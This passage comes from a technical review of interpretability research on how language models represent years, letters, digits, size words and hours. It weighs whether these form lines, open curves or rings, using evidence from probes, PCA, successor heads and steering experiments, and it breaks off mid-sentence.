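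In the Wikipedia embeddings, the smooth curves had noticeable kinks at the First and Second World Wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about the events of those years. This concentration of articles breaks translation symmetry, because 1942 and 1944 share an association that two quieter years the same distance apart lack. The kinks were local, and the curve continued after each war.

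The other distortion appeared only in Gemma and comes closest to the intuition that years repeat. In a table of dot products between all pairs of years, bright lines parallel to the diagonal showed that years a century apart, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into single digits, so all three years end in the tokens "3" and "5". The word embeddings gave each year a single vector regardless of its digits.

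The similarity therefore seems to come from the digits and not from anything that happens once a century. Karkada and colleagues did not test this, for instance by writing the years out in words. But other models also encode how years are written. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how similar two years are and trained linear probes on the activations. In the later layers of several larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, the probes could recover the number of digit changes needed to turn one year into the other. By this measure, 1835 and 1934 are equally close to 1935. Models use related base-ten features when they add numbers.

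A model can represent years as a smooth timeline while also representing numbers that end in the same digits as similar. The shared digits create repeated similarities along the curve but do not join its ends.

### Reading a straight timeline off a curve

Before anyone had described this curve, researchers had concluded that time is linear in language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models three lists of names:

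- 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000
- 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020
- 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020

Gurnee and Tegmark recorded the activation on the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict the date. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the probes reached an R² (where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 for the year of death, 0.89 for the release date and 0.75 for the date of the headline. Nonlinear probes with 256 neurons did no better, at 0.84, 0.88 and 0.74. They took this as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly, "or at the very least" that a linear probe can decode it.

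Only the weaker conclusion follows, because a linear probe can also read a date from a curve. A probe adds up the components with weights of its choice, and a suitable sum of waves comes close to a straight line:

x ≈ (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

This is the Fourier series of x. A probe that uses only the first few components truncates the series, and its error comes from the missing waves. The nth wave accounts for a share 6/(π²n²) of the variance in x, so the first captures 61%, the first two 76% and the first ten 94%. After R waves, the remaining error is at most 6/(π²R) of the variance. Each sine comes with a cosine that doesn't help the probe, so R waves take up about 2R components. Karkada and colleagues used this to prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/r when the probe uses the first r components.

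The proof covers a closed cycle, which is the harder case. A straight scale on a ring has to jump from its highest value to its lowest where the ends meet, and smooth waves approximate a jump poorly. A timeline has no such jump. In the example with σ = 0.5, PC1 explains 92% of the variance in the year, and PC1 and PC3 together explain 98%. An R² of 0.9 is therefore compatible with a horseshoe.

Karkada and colleagues tested the decoding on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they trained a probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the others. As they gave the probe more components, its error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. Its error on the other years spiked when the number of components reached 60, the number of training years, because the probe could then fit the training years exactly. Penalising large weights, as Gurnee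 and Tegmark had done, removed this peak.

Gurnee and Tegmark had also seen a sign of the curve. When they restricted their probes to the largest principal components, the probes needed far fewer components to put the dates in order than to predict the dates themselves. They concluded that the models had their own coordinates for time, which the probe had to convert into calendar years. Under the theory of Karkada and colleagues, this happens because the slowest waves are enough to put most years in order, while exact dates also require the faster ones.

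Besides obscuring curvature, a high R² doesn't show how much a language model adds to word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the experiment on historical figures with word embeddings. Averaging the vectors of the words in a person's name gave an R² of 0.42–0.57 for the year of death, compared with 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Embeddings trained on each person's Wikipedia article and its links reached 0.80 on the people they covered, close to Llama's 0.82 on the same people. Much of what the probes read was therefore already in word associations, as the co-occurrence theory would suggest.

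Barenholtz also found that the timeline was coarse. The figures' deaths span almost 2,800 years, so knowing only the century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Within a century, Llama's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true years. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the century could predict, the R² dropped to 0.01 or less.

Such results could also come from a separate direction for each century, which the probe then puts in order. Gurnee and Tegmark had tried to rule this out by training probes without any figures from one century and then testing them on that century, which barely reduced accuracy. The share of figures that a probe placed closer to a person's correct date than it placed that person rose from 11.5% to 11.9%, where chance would give 50%. Barenholtz left out a fifth of all figures at a time, in blocks of consecutive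 death years, and the R² for Llama 2 7B fell to 0.19. The models seem to represent roughly how the centuries follow each other, but a probe cannot extend the scale far beyond the dates it was trained on.

This doubt applies to the names of people who lived long ago. Barenholtz did not reanalyse the songs, films and books. Their dates all lie within 70 years, so sorting them by century could not explain the R² of 0.89. The evidence for a fine-grained order is much better for the year numbers themselves.

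### Distance along the curve

That evidence comes from Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They re-examined GPT-2's representations of years, which Engels and colleagues had called circular, using the same layer and SAE. They scaled every activation to length 1, which removes differences in intensity, and looked at three principal components instead of two. The years 1900 to 1999 then formed a single curve that bent through all three dimensions.

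To measure the order along this curve, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest route through these links from the average point for 1900 to every other point. Route length ranked the years almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. This is strong evidence against a ring. If 1999 were next to 1900, the shortest routes to the later years would pass directly from 1900 to 1999, so the distances would rise until about 1950 and then fall.

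Modell and colleagues studied what distance means on such a curve. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of years between two dates. Their first hypothesis is that values and directions in the model correspond one to one and continuously. If so, the shape in the model must be connected in the same way as the concept, so a timeline can become a bent curve but not a closed loop.

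Their second hypothesis adds that, for values close together, the cosine similarity of two representations depends only on the distance d between the values:

cosine similarity = g(d²)

Here g is a smooth function that decreases from 1 at d = 0. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance in the model is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. When d is very small, this is about −2g′(0)d², so a small step in the concept becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long in the model. A long path consists of many small steps, each stretched by the same factor. Modell and colleagues therefore proved that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept, however much the curve bends. Straight-line distances through the surrounding space need not be proportional to distances in the concept.

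GPT-2 failed this test when d was the plain number of years, because recent years were farther apart along the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the correlation between the two kinds of distance rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the midpoint of the century is 1970.

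They chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, and they tested it on one century in one model, so the good fit alone would not be very convincing. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. They had 12 models rate the similarity of all pairs of years from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings per model, and compared the ratings with three distances: the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, the number of digits to change, and a distance that uses the logarithm of how far each year is from 2025. The distance based on 2025 fitted best for most models, especially the larger ones. When the prompt described the years as "numbers" instead, the ordinary logarithm usually fitted best.

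Li and colleagues assumed the date of 2025 in advance. When they looked for the region where neighbouring years seemed least alike, they got 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B. They also found that three text embedding models placed years in the distant past close to one another, and did the same with future years. For future years, they attribute this to texts recording few distinct events that would set one year apart from the next.

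These results are evidence against exact translation symmetry. On the scale of Li and colleagues, 1970 and 2020 are 23 times as far apart as 1525 and 1575, although both gaps are 50 years. But the curve would stay open even if co-occurrence depended on distance along a logarithmic scale instead of a linear one. Its waves would be stretched in some places and squeezed in others, and the difference between the recent end and the distant end would, if anything, make them harder to join.

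The smooth function g poses a more technical problem. Under the exponential kernel, the squared distance between two nearby years grows in proportion to the gap between them, but Modell and colleagues need it to grow with the square of the gap. These requirements conflict at the shortest distances unless a model keeps only the slower waves, which rounds off the kernel's sharp peak. Modell and colleagues did use such reduced representations. For text embeddings, they had to keep only the first few principal components before distances behaved as predicted, and the SAE had already reduced the GPT-2 years to a few dimensions.

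### Dates in five languages

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a well-ordered timeline helps a model, and compared its influence with that of how the model splits dates into tokens. They translated 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote each version in four date formats, for a total of 15,000 questions. Some formats used the Islamic or the Chinese lunar calendar.

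For the timeline, they recorded activations for dates from 1990 to 2024 and trained linear probes to predict the year, month and day. They call the probes' R² temporal linearity. For the tokens, they built a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a tokenizer splits a year, loses a separator, produces extra tokens or otherwise departs from a clean division into year, month and day. They weighted these factors to match people's ratings of how badly a date had been broken up. Gemma 3 splits "2034" into four digits in every language, but it also breaks "Oktoba", the Hausa word for October, into three pieces. The Hausa date scores 0.78, compared with 0.50 for a German one.

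Whether linearity or broken-up dates mattered more depended on the language. Models with higher linearity were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75), less clearly in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and hardly at all in Hausa (0.10). The pattern was nearly reversed for broken-up dates, whose correlation with accuracy in date arithmetic was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models showed the same split between the two groups of languages. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models see enough broken-up dates in English, German and Chinese to learn to put the pieces back together.

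The linearity of the year usually predicted accuracy better than that of the month or day. Results for months and days were weaker and less consistent, which Bhatia and colleagues read as a sign that models represent them less robustly. The results for months may also be weaker because a model could represent the months as an excellent ring and still score poorly on linearity. A linear probe for the month number fits a scale from January to December, and on a perfect ring of twelve months it could reach an R² of only 0.63 from the plane of the ring.

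When applied to years, the same measure cannot distinguish a line from an open curve, particularly over a span of only 35 years, which is too short for the curve to bend much. The results are also correlational, because Bhatia and colleagues did not change any activations. Better models may simply have both straighter timelines and more correct answers. Arabic and Hausa are also too few to represent all languages with little training text.

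## Letters, digits and size words: ordered lists that do not wrap around

The alphabet, the digits and words for size have an order and two ends, like a timeline, so the co-occurrence theory predicts an open curve for them too if items close together in the list also appear together more often in text. A theory based on the comparisons a model has to make predicts a straight line instead, so the two ends stay apart under both theories.

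### What would put Z next to A

Some ciphers use the alphabet as a cycle in which A follows Z. Karkada and colleagues' proof for the months covers any set of words whose co-occurrence depends only on distance around a cycle, so it would apply to letters if their co-occurrence in ordinary text followed that pattern. Z and A would have to appear together as often as A and B, and Y and B as often as A and D. Of the 325 possible pairs of letters, 78 are closer around the cycle than along the list, and all of them would have to appear together more often than their distance along the list would predict.

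The phrase "from A to Z" raises the co-occurrence of only one pair of letters, A and Z. Suppose that for all other pairs, co-occurrence depends only on distance in the alphabet and drops to 37% over six letters, so that neighbours score 0.85. Then no set of vectors can give A and Z a score above 0.30, because A must stay close to B and Z to Y, and B and Y are far apart.

Single letters are also hard to study because they have many other uses. "A" and "I" are words. Letters serve as initials, vitamin names and school grades, which in the United States skip from D to F. They also label list items, starting at A and usually stopping long before Z. A, B and C therefore probably appear together much more often than letters the same distance apart near the end of the alphabet, which would break translation symmetry. All of this is inference, since there appears to be no study devoted to the geometry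 of letters in language models or to their co-occurrence.

### Attention heads that produce the next letter

Most of the evidence on letters comes from research into how models continue a sequence. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn the activation for "Monday" into a prediction of "Tuesday", and "A" into "B". They tested eight lists, including numbers, months and the letters A to Z. They called a head a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it favoured the next item over every other item on the same list. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted Monday as the successor of Sunday and January as the successor of December, but they gave Z no successor, so their scores can't show whether any head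 maps Z back to A.

The researchers did find that a model encodes a letter's place in the alphabet. In Pythia 1.4B, an open research model, they trained two linear maps to split a token's early activation into its position and the list it belongs to. Combining the position of "February" with the list of "A", for example, should give "B". Such combinations decoded correctly for all the held-out pairs. The researchers then tried Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. "II" and "VII" decoded as 2 and 7, but "I", "V" and "X" decoded as 9, 22 and 24, their places in the alphabet.

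Letters share less with numbers than this suggests. Gould and colleagues also found ten directions that encode a number's last digit, and the direction for 2 was active on "32", "second" and "February". By subtracting one digit's direction and adding another's, they could change which item the head produced next. When the new digit was larger than the old one, this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. It failed for days and letters. A linear map therefore seems able to extract a letter's position, but the head does not use the last-digit directions to get from one letter to the next.

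The head's behaviour on real text supports the guess about list labels. The prompts where it mattered most included a list with "(A)" just before "(B)", and a chemical name ending in "A" that the text then paired with "B". Across 64 prompts that continued a numbered list, this head raised the score of the correct next item more than any other head did.

Two related studies report no results for letters. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes a head that gives the next number word 91% of the time. Given a month, it produces the next rank rather than the next month, so "February" would lead to "third". *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters on days, months, ordinals and numbers. The models predicted the next item correctly 76–81% of the time, but apparently in different ways. In two of them,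 the leading candidate heads attended mainly to the current item, while in Pythia 1B the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the preceding token.

None of these results requires a particular shape, because a model could learn that B follows A, C follows B and so on as 25 separate facts, with the letters represented at random positions.

### A curve from C to Z

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that named a letter and asked for the letter one or two places later. The 48 prompts had answers from C to Z. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activation on the last prompt token over the two prompts for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the 24 averages. The curve for letters was open, while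 their curves for weekdays and months formed loops.

However, the researchers had decided in advance to fit an open curve through the letters, in alphabetical order, and a closed one through days and months. A and B were never answers, and the researchers dropped every question that would go past Z. The experiment therefore could not have shown Z next to A. It also measured the letter the model was about to write, which may not have the same geometry as a letter the model reads.

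Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 between distances along this curve and distances along a similar curve fitted to the model's output probabilities. This is weaker evidence that the curves match than it looks, because both distances add up steps between the same letters in the same order and would correlate strongly for almost any two shapes.

Their steering experiment is better evidence. When they moved the activation along the curve from one letter to another, the model's prediction passed through the letters in between. When they moved it in a straight line, the prediction jumped between non-adjacent letters, and the probabilities were almost three times as far from those the model normally produces. If the letters lay in order on a straight line, the straight path would also have passed through the letters in between. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the straight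 path replaced the whole activation and the curved path replaced only its 64 main components. Still, the letters in this task appear to follow a curve, as the co-occurrence theory predicts.

### Why comparisons could produce a straight line

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) derives a straight line without using co-occurrence. The idea comes from psychology. Someone who learns that A is less than B and B is less than C can infer that A is less than C. People and many animals do this faster for items far apart in the order, as though reading positions off a mental number line.

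Singh assumes that a model compares items along one fixed direction w of length 1. Item i has the vector h_i and the score s_i = w · h_i, and the model ranks item j above item i if s_j is larger. Training covers only neighbouring items, and Singh requires their scores to differ by at least some margin γ:

s_{i+1} − s_i ≥ γ

The weight-decay penalty favours the solution with the smallest total squared length, |h₁|² + … + |h_N|². Singh proves that this solution is an evenly spaced line.

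Each vector has a part along w and a part perpendicular to it, and its squared length is s_i² plus the squared length of the perpendicular part. The comparisons don't depend on the perpendicular part, so the solution that minimizes squared length sets it to zero, which leaves the items on a line.

The items are evenly spaced because any gap wider than γ wastes length. Singh shows this by sliding the items on either side of such a gap towards each other. It also follows from an identity, in which m is the average score:

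s₁² + … + s_N² = N m² + (1/N) × sum over all pairs i < j of (s_j − s_i)²

Items j − i places apart must differ by at least (j − i)γ, so the right-hand side is smallest when m is zero and every gap is exactly γ.

No single direction can satisfy the same inequalities for a cyclic order. If each month had to score at least γ more than the month before it, including January after December, the twelve differences would have to add up to at least 12γ. But they always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

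The proof is correct, but its assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. If the model reads items only along w and is penalized for using any other direction, the best solution uses only w. In a language model, the vector for "small" also has to support grammar, style and the word's other uses. The proof also treats the attention and other layers of the transformer as a single fixed direction, and it doesn't show that training reaches the best solution.

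Singh also argues that the line should stretch at both ends, because the end items appear in only one comparison each. This contradicts the proof, which already accounts for that and finds equal gaps. Stretched ends could instead come from the penalty used in actual training, which keeps rewarding wider gaps beyond any fixed margin. Widening the last gap moves only one item further out, while widening a middle gap moves about half the items outward on each side. With 15 evenly spaced items, the middle gap is four times as hard to widen as the last one.

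### The line in small transformers

Singh trained one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters on 10, 15 or 20 invented items with a hidden order. The training data included only comparisons between neighbours. With 15 items, there were 28 comparisons in training and 182 in the test, counting both directions.

The models learned the training comparisons almost immediately. Accuracy on the distant pairs rose later, together with the share of variance along PC1. At best, position along PC1 correlated with the hidden order at 0.96, for 15 items. The models were also more confident about items that were further apart, as people and animals are. The line did not form in models trained without weight decay.

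This agrees with the theory, except that both the accuracy and the line deteriorated as training continued, even though the weight decay that supposedly favours the line was still applied. Singh treats this as a matter of how training unfolds, which the proof does not cover. All the reported figures come from the point in training when accuracy on the distant pairs was highest, so they show the line at or near its clearest.

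### Digits, size words and months in Qwen

Singh then looked for such lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba. The lists were the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months, and adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". Singh gave the model each word on its own and, if the tokenizer split a word into several pieces, averaged the activations over those pieces. Because a language model also represents many other things, Singh looked for the order in any of the first three principal components.

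The digits' positions had a correlation of about 0.81 with their order, but along PC2 rather than PC1. PC1 mostly separated 0 from the other digits, perhaps because 0 has such different uses. The adjectives for small and large sizes fell at opposite ends, though Singh ranks the size words below the digits in one place and above them in another. The months had the weakest correlation, at 0.41.

An open curve like that of the years would also give the digits a high score. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, had already found such a curve for the numbers from 1 to 100. They studied the word embeddings of eight versions of ALBERT, a family of language models from Google. The numbers traced a rough horseshoe in the first two principal components, with larger numbers closer together and round numbers nearer the middle. Shorter lists looked more like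 lines. "Hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" were in the right order along PC1 in all eight versions, and so were "first" to "seventh". "Eighth", "ninth" and "tenth" were bunched together and often out of order.

Singh interprets the low score for the months as a sign of their cyclic order, but many arrangements besides a ring also score lower than a line, including a star, separate fragments and no order at all. With the twelve months in random order, the best of three components would still have an average correlation of 0.41 with the calendar, the same figure that Singh reports.

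A clean ring would have scored higher. The two components of a perfect ring together explain 63% of the variance in the month number, so at least one of them has a correlation of 0.56 or more with the month number, however PCA rotates the ring. The result for Qwen could still come from a ring that is distorted or lies partly outside the first three components, but only a direct test of the distances between months could show that. Singh did not run one, and lists cyclic orders as future work.

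Singh also trained a probe for each list and found that the probes' directions were almost at right angles to each other (cosine similarity below 0.2). This seems to conflict with the shared positions that Gould and colleagues found. But each of Singh's probes was trained on only about a dozen words, in a space with more than a thousand dimensions, so the probes could easily have different directions even if the lists shared one. Gould and colleagues trained their maps to transfer positions from one list to another, so they were more likely to find what the lists have in common.

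### Why a model might bend a line

Singh's models only had to decide which of two items ranks higher, and a line is enough for that. Other tasks, such as counting characters, require more. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts from 1 to 150 along a curve. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but it takes six principal components to capture 95% of the variance in the average activations for the 150 counts.

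Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the bending. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to distinguish them despite noise, so a straight line of 150 counts would have to be very long. A curve can keep neighbours apart without very large activations.

A curve also lets the model match one number with another. To detect when a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current count with the usual line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest just before the end of the line. A linear map can only stretch, shift or flip a one-dimensional scale, not rotate it. When the researchers replaced the count in the six-dimensional space with a different one, the model changed its prediction of where the line should break, so it uses this representation.

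### Four other ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether such curves also appear for other ordered quantities. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B on four tasks: how many brackets are open, how far a line of Python code is indented, where a cell is in a table, and what a number's order of magnitude is, rounded down. They averaged the activations for each value and ran PCA on the averages. They also trained probes to read the value from single tokens.

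| Quantity | Values | Best probe result in each model | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Power of ten | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that a model forms a clean one-dimensional curve when it can get the value from the token itself, as they believe it can for brackets and table columns. Indentation and table rows, which require information from other tokens, mostly took up more dimensions. Powers of ten showed no clear order, even though probes could partly decode them.

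The result for brackets is weak. In Gemma 2 2B, the average for depth 0 pointed in its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical. One outlier can put most of the variance on PC1, as the digit 0 did in Singh's experiment. The probes got at least 99% of the training examples right but little more than half of the test examples. The averages look more like a division between no open brackets and some than an ordered curve.

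The explanation is also doubtful. The same opening bracket can appear at any depth and the same separator in any column, so in both cases the model usually has to count earlier tokens. The split between the tasks also differs between models. In the middle layers of Qwen3 4B, PC1 accounted for nearly all the variance for indentation and table rows as well.

That leaves table columns as the best example. Unlike the character counts, they have more than 90% of their variance along one direction. Bending the line may be less useful when a model has only nine columns to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues did find rippled curves for the rows and columns of larger tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

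Bassi and Tomar also replaced the activations along the three main directions for each quantity with those from a token that had a different value. For table columns, this reduced the probe's accuracy by 65–83 percentage points, while doing the same with three random directions reduced it by less than one point. The information is therefore concentrated in those three main directions. They did not test whether the models' own predictions changed.

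### Waves that fit both lists and cycles

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, used a probe made of waves. They had developed it for numbers, whose activations contain many regular waves. The probe multiplies an activation x by a matrix W to get a short list of numbers, (Wx)₁, (Wx)₂ and so on. The score for label r is then

sum over k of a_k sin(φ_k + f_k r) (Wx)_k

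The probe learns the size a_k, starting point φ_k and frequency f_k of every wave, and predicts the label with the highest score. The waves also have values at labels that were missing from training, so the probe can in principle predict those labels too.

The researchers tested this in six models on the seven weekdays, the twelve months and the number words from "one" to "ten", but not on letters. They trained the probe on all items but one and tested it on the missing one, so a weekday probe had only six training examples. The new probe found 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months in every model, while an earlier wave-based probe found 3 to 7 days and 5 to 10 months. In five of the models, the new probe found only 5 to 8 of the ten number words. These are the best results for each probe, so they may somewhat overstate how well the probes work.

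All the errors for days and months fell on the first item, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. They suspect a flaw in the probe, which numbers its labels from zero. At r = 0, a wave's frequency has no effect on the score.

The probe used by Štefánik and colleagues could often name an item missing from its training, which shows that the models place these words in a regular order. Štefánik and colleagues say that their results extend the discovery of circular representations to other ordered lists, but the results do not show that the order is circular. Nothing in the probe requires its waves to return to their starting point after the last item, and the open curve of the years is also made of waves. The number words are a clear example of a list that is not circular, since "ten" does not lead back to "one".

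## Hours of the day: a clock written in numbers

Unlike years and letters, hours wrap around, so 23:00 is one hour before 00:00. If texts mention nearby hours together, including across midnight, the co-occurrence theory predicts a ring of 24 hours. Many other words belong to a time of day, such as "breakfast", "sunset" and "asleep", and could support this ring as seasonal words support the ring of months. But hours have few names of their own and writers mostly use numbers for them, so several of the conditions for a ring may not hold.

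### What borrowed names would do to the ring

Karkada and colleagues tested their theory on months and years but not on hours, so what follows is an inference from the theory's conditions.

"23" is usually a count, an age, a day of the month or a page number. In those uses it belongs with 22 and 24, not with 0, so the sequence doesn't wrap around from 23 to 0. Suppose that co-occurrence drops to 37% over six steps in both uses, and that the M* of the number tokens is a weighted average of a clock pattern and an ordinary number pattern. The hours then form a horseshoe with a gap between 23 and 0 instead of a closed ring. With equal weights, the step from 23 to 0 is 1.9 times as long as every other step. If the clock pattern gets only a tenth of the weight, the step is 2.4 times as long, and 23 is slightly farther from 0 than 12 is.

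The 12-hour clock causes a different problem, because "3" can mean 3 a.m. or 3 p.m., and a word embedding has one vector for both. Averaging the two hours cancels the once-a-day wave, which has opposite values twelve hours apart, but leaves the twice-a-day wave, which has the same value at both. The twelve names can still form a ring, with 12 next to 1, but one trip around it covers twelve hours rather than a full day. This ring would also be weaker, because with the kernel used earlier for the months (σ = 0.5, which is six hours on a 24-hour cycle), the twice-a-day wave has only about a third of the variance of the once-a-day wave.

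Adding "a.m." or "p.m." separates the two hours again, but along its own direction. This would produce two copies of the clock face, one above the other. Over a day, the path would circle the first copy, cross to the second at noon, circle that one, and cross back at midnight, forming a closed loop. But if the copies are far apart, PC1 only separates a.m. from p.m., and a plot of the next two components puts 3 a.m. on top of 3 p.m.

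People also write some hours far more often than others, but M* compares each pair with what chance would give, so a word's overall frequency cancels out. Particular pairs are a bigger problem. Opening hours, for example, put 9 and 5 together, although 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. are eight hours apart. Midnight is probably the worst case, because its number in 24-hour notation is "00", which is also how the minutes of every full hour are written. As a result, "00" occurs with all the hours about equally, which would damage the ring where it has to close.

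A language model can use context to tell these meanings apart, which a word embedding can't do, but notation still affects how well models handle hours. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B what time it would be in a given number of hours, up to 24. The model got 93% right when the prompt specified 24-hour time, 86% when it mentioned learning 24-hour time in the military, and 39% when it asked about a flight without mentioning the notation. Some of the wrong answers to the flight question may have been correct times in 12-hour form, though the wording of the prompts differed in other ways too. Gupta and colleagues had to add up the probabilities of 625 written forms, including "7pm", "7 p.m." and "19:00", to work out which hour the same model was predicting.

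### Clock times at the weekday token

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the time of day fills the gaps between the weekdays on their ring, as Engels and colleagues had suggested. If it did, late on Monday would lie partway to Tuesday. Using the PCA described earlier, they analyzed Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the weekday token in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The time comes before the weekday, so the model can already have copied it to that token.

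The hours and the weekdays turned out to be almost completely separate. PC1 held 19.5% of the total variance, nearly all of it due to the clock time. PC2 and PC3, which contain the weekday ring, held 13.5% and 11.5%. When the researchers averaged the activations for each hour, 99.8% of the variation among these averages lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. The main direction for clock time was at 88° to that plane, where 90° would be a right angle. (The paper gives 22 hours in its main text but 210 prompts in its appendix. Seven days with 22 hours each would make only 154, so the exact set of times is unclear.)

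These figures show that the weekday's activation has one dominant direction for clock time. The hours cannot form an even ring at this token, because an even ring needs two directions with equal variance. PC2 and PC3 belong almost entirely to the weekdays, and every later component is smaller than PC3, so a second direction for the hours can hold at most about 11.5% of the variance, which is 59% of what the first holds. The hours could still form a flattened ring or an open curve. On the timeline with σ = 0.5, the second component had 57% of the variance of the first.

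The share of variation along PC1 that comes from clock time doesn't establish the order of the hours either, because it counts any differences between hours. A direction that only separated morning from afternoon could score as high as one that ran smoothly from early to late.

A second experiment suggests that the model does use a direction from early to late, and that it lies off the weekday ring. The researchers computed the difference between activations for "late" and "early" prompts, removed the part that ran along the ring, and used the rest to steer the model on sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This moved the predicted hour 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier, whereas steering along the ring moved it by less than 0.02 hours. The experiment didn't test whether this direction is the same as PC1.

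This prompt also gives a reason to expect a line, because the hours of a day wrap around only if the date can change. "It was 00:00 on Monday" and "It was 23:00 on Monday" fix the day, so the two times are 23 hours apart, but a ring would place them side by side. A line from early to late is more accurate for a model that has to track when on Monday something happened. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether hours form their own ring, though it is a good test of whether they lie along the weekday ring.

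Bhalla and colleagues used the same model and nearly the same sentence, "It's {time} on" followed by a day, in 420 versions. They read the last token at layer 19 and classified the result as a circle, but they labelled the points by day and did not report a shape for the times. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted curves to weekdays, months, letters and ages, but not to hours.

### A circular probe at the hour itself

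Feucht and colleagues looked at the token that names the hour. Their prompt began "In 24-hour time, it is now 13:00" and asked for the time some hours later, so answers often had to pass midnight. They reduced the activations to their first five principal components and then trained a linear probe to produce two numbers for each hour h:

sin(2πh/24) and cos(2πh/24)

If the probe succeeds, its two outputs form a circle when plotted against each other, with 23 next to 0. The researchers did the same for weekdays and months. They report recovering circular structure at the input token across the model's layers, but their text does not include a separate score for hours. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they could not reliably recover a circle until layers 22 to 25 of 32.

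This need not contradict the single dominant direction that Gupta and colleagues found in the same model, because a probe for a circle can also succeed on an open curve. Each component of an open curve is a wave, and the probe can combine these waves so that the two ends nearly meet, while ignoring the dimensions in which the ends are far apart. On the timeline with σ = 0.5, the first five components are enough to reproduce both the sine and the cosine with an R² above 0.99. The numbers from 0 to 23, arranged on a horseshoe as ordinary numbers, could therefore pass this test even if the model doesn't connect 23 back to 0 at midnight.

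A control would be to run the same probe on sentences such as "There were 13 people in the room". If a circle fit equally well there, it would come from the numbers and not from their use as clock times. Without that comparison, the result is weak evidence that the model represents hours as a circle.

Other findings from the same study suggest that hours stay close to ordinary numbers. The researchers looked for directions at the last token that they could patch to change the model's starting hour. They tried sets of several sizes and kept the best, which was usually the largest. For weekdays and months, eight directions were enough to reach their target of 90% success on at least one of the quantities they tested. Hours missed that target with eight, so the researchers allowed up to sixteen, as they did for plain addition. With sixteen, patching the starting hour worked 94% of the time.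 A flat ring would need only two directions, though sixteen is not an exact count of dimensions, and hours may need more than weekdays simply because there are 24 of them. The model also treats the day as having a start and an end when it adds hours. It was right every time the sum stayed within the day, but only 61% of the time when it did not.

### Quarter hours in seven models

Tiblias and colleagues compared several shapes directly, using the ideal distances introduced earlier. In each prompt, three people did the same thing at different times, and the model had to say who had done it most recently, given the current time. In one example, people watched a film at 23:15, 11:45 and 7:15, and the current time was 2:58. The right answer is the person who watched at 23:15, so the task requires going back past midnight. The three people's times were all on the quarter hour, which gives 96 possible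 values.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 500 random resamples of the data for seven versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The circle fitted best in all seven, but the fit was poor. The score is −log S, where S is the squared error of the distances as a fraction of the squared ideal distances, so higher is better. Times scored between 1.13 and 1.40 for a circle, compared with 1.86 to 2.86 for calendar dates.

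The researchers checked their method by shuffling the labels, which destroys any real order. For dates, the score of the best shape then fell by between 0.93 and 2.08. For times it fell much less:

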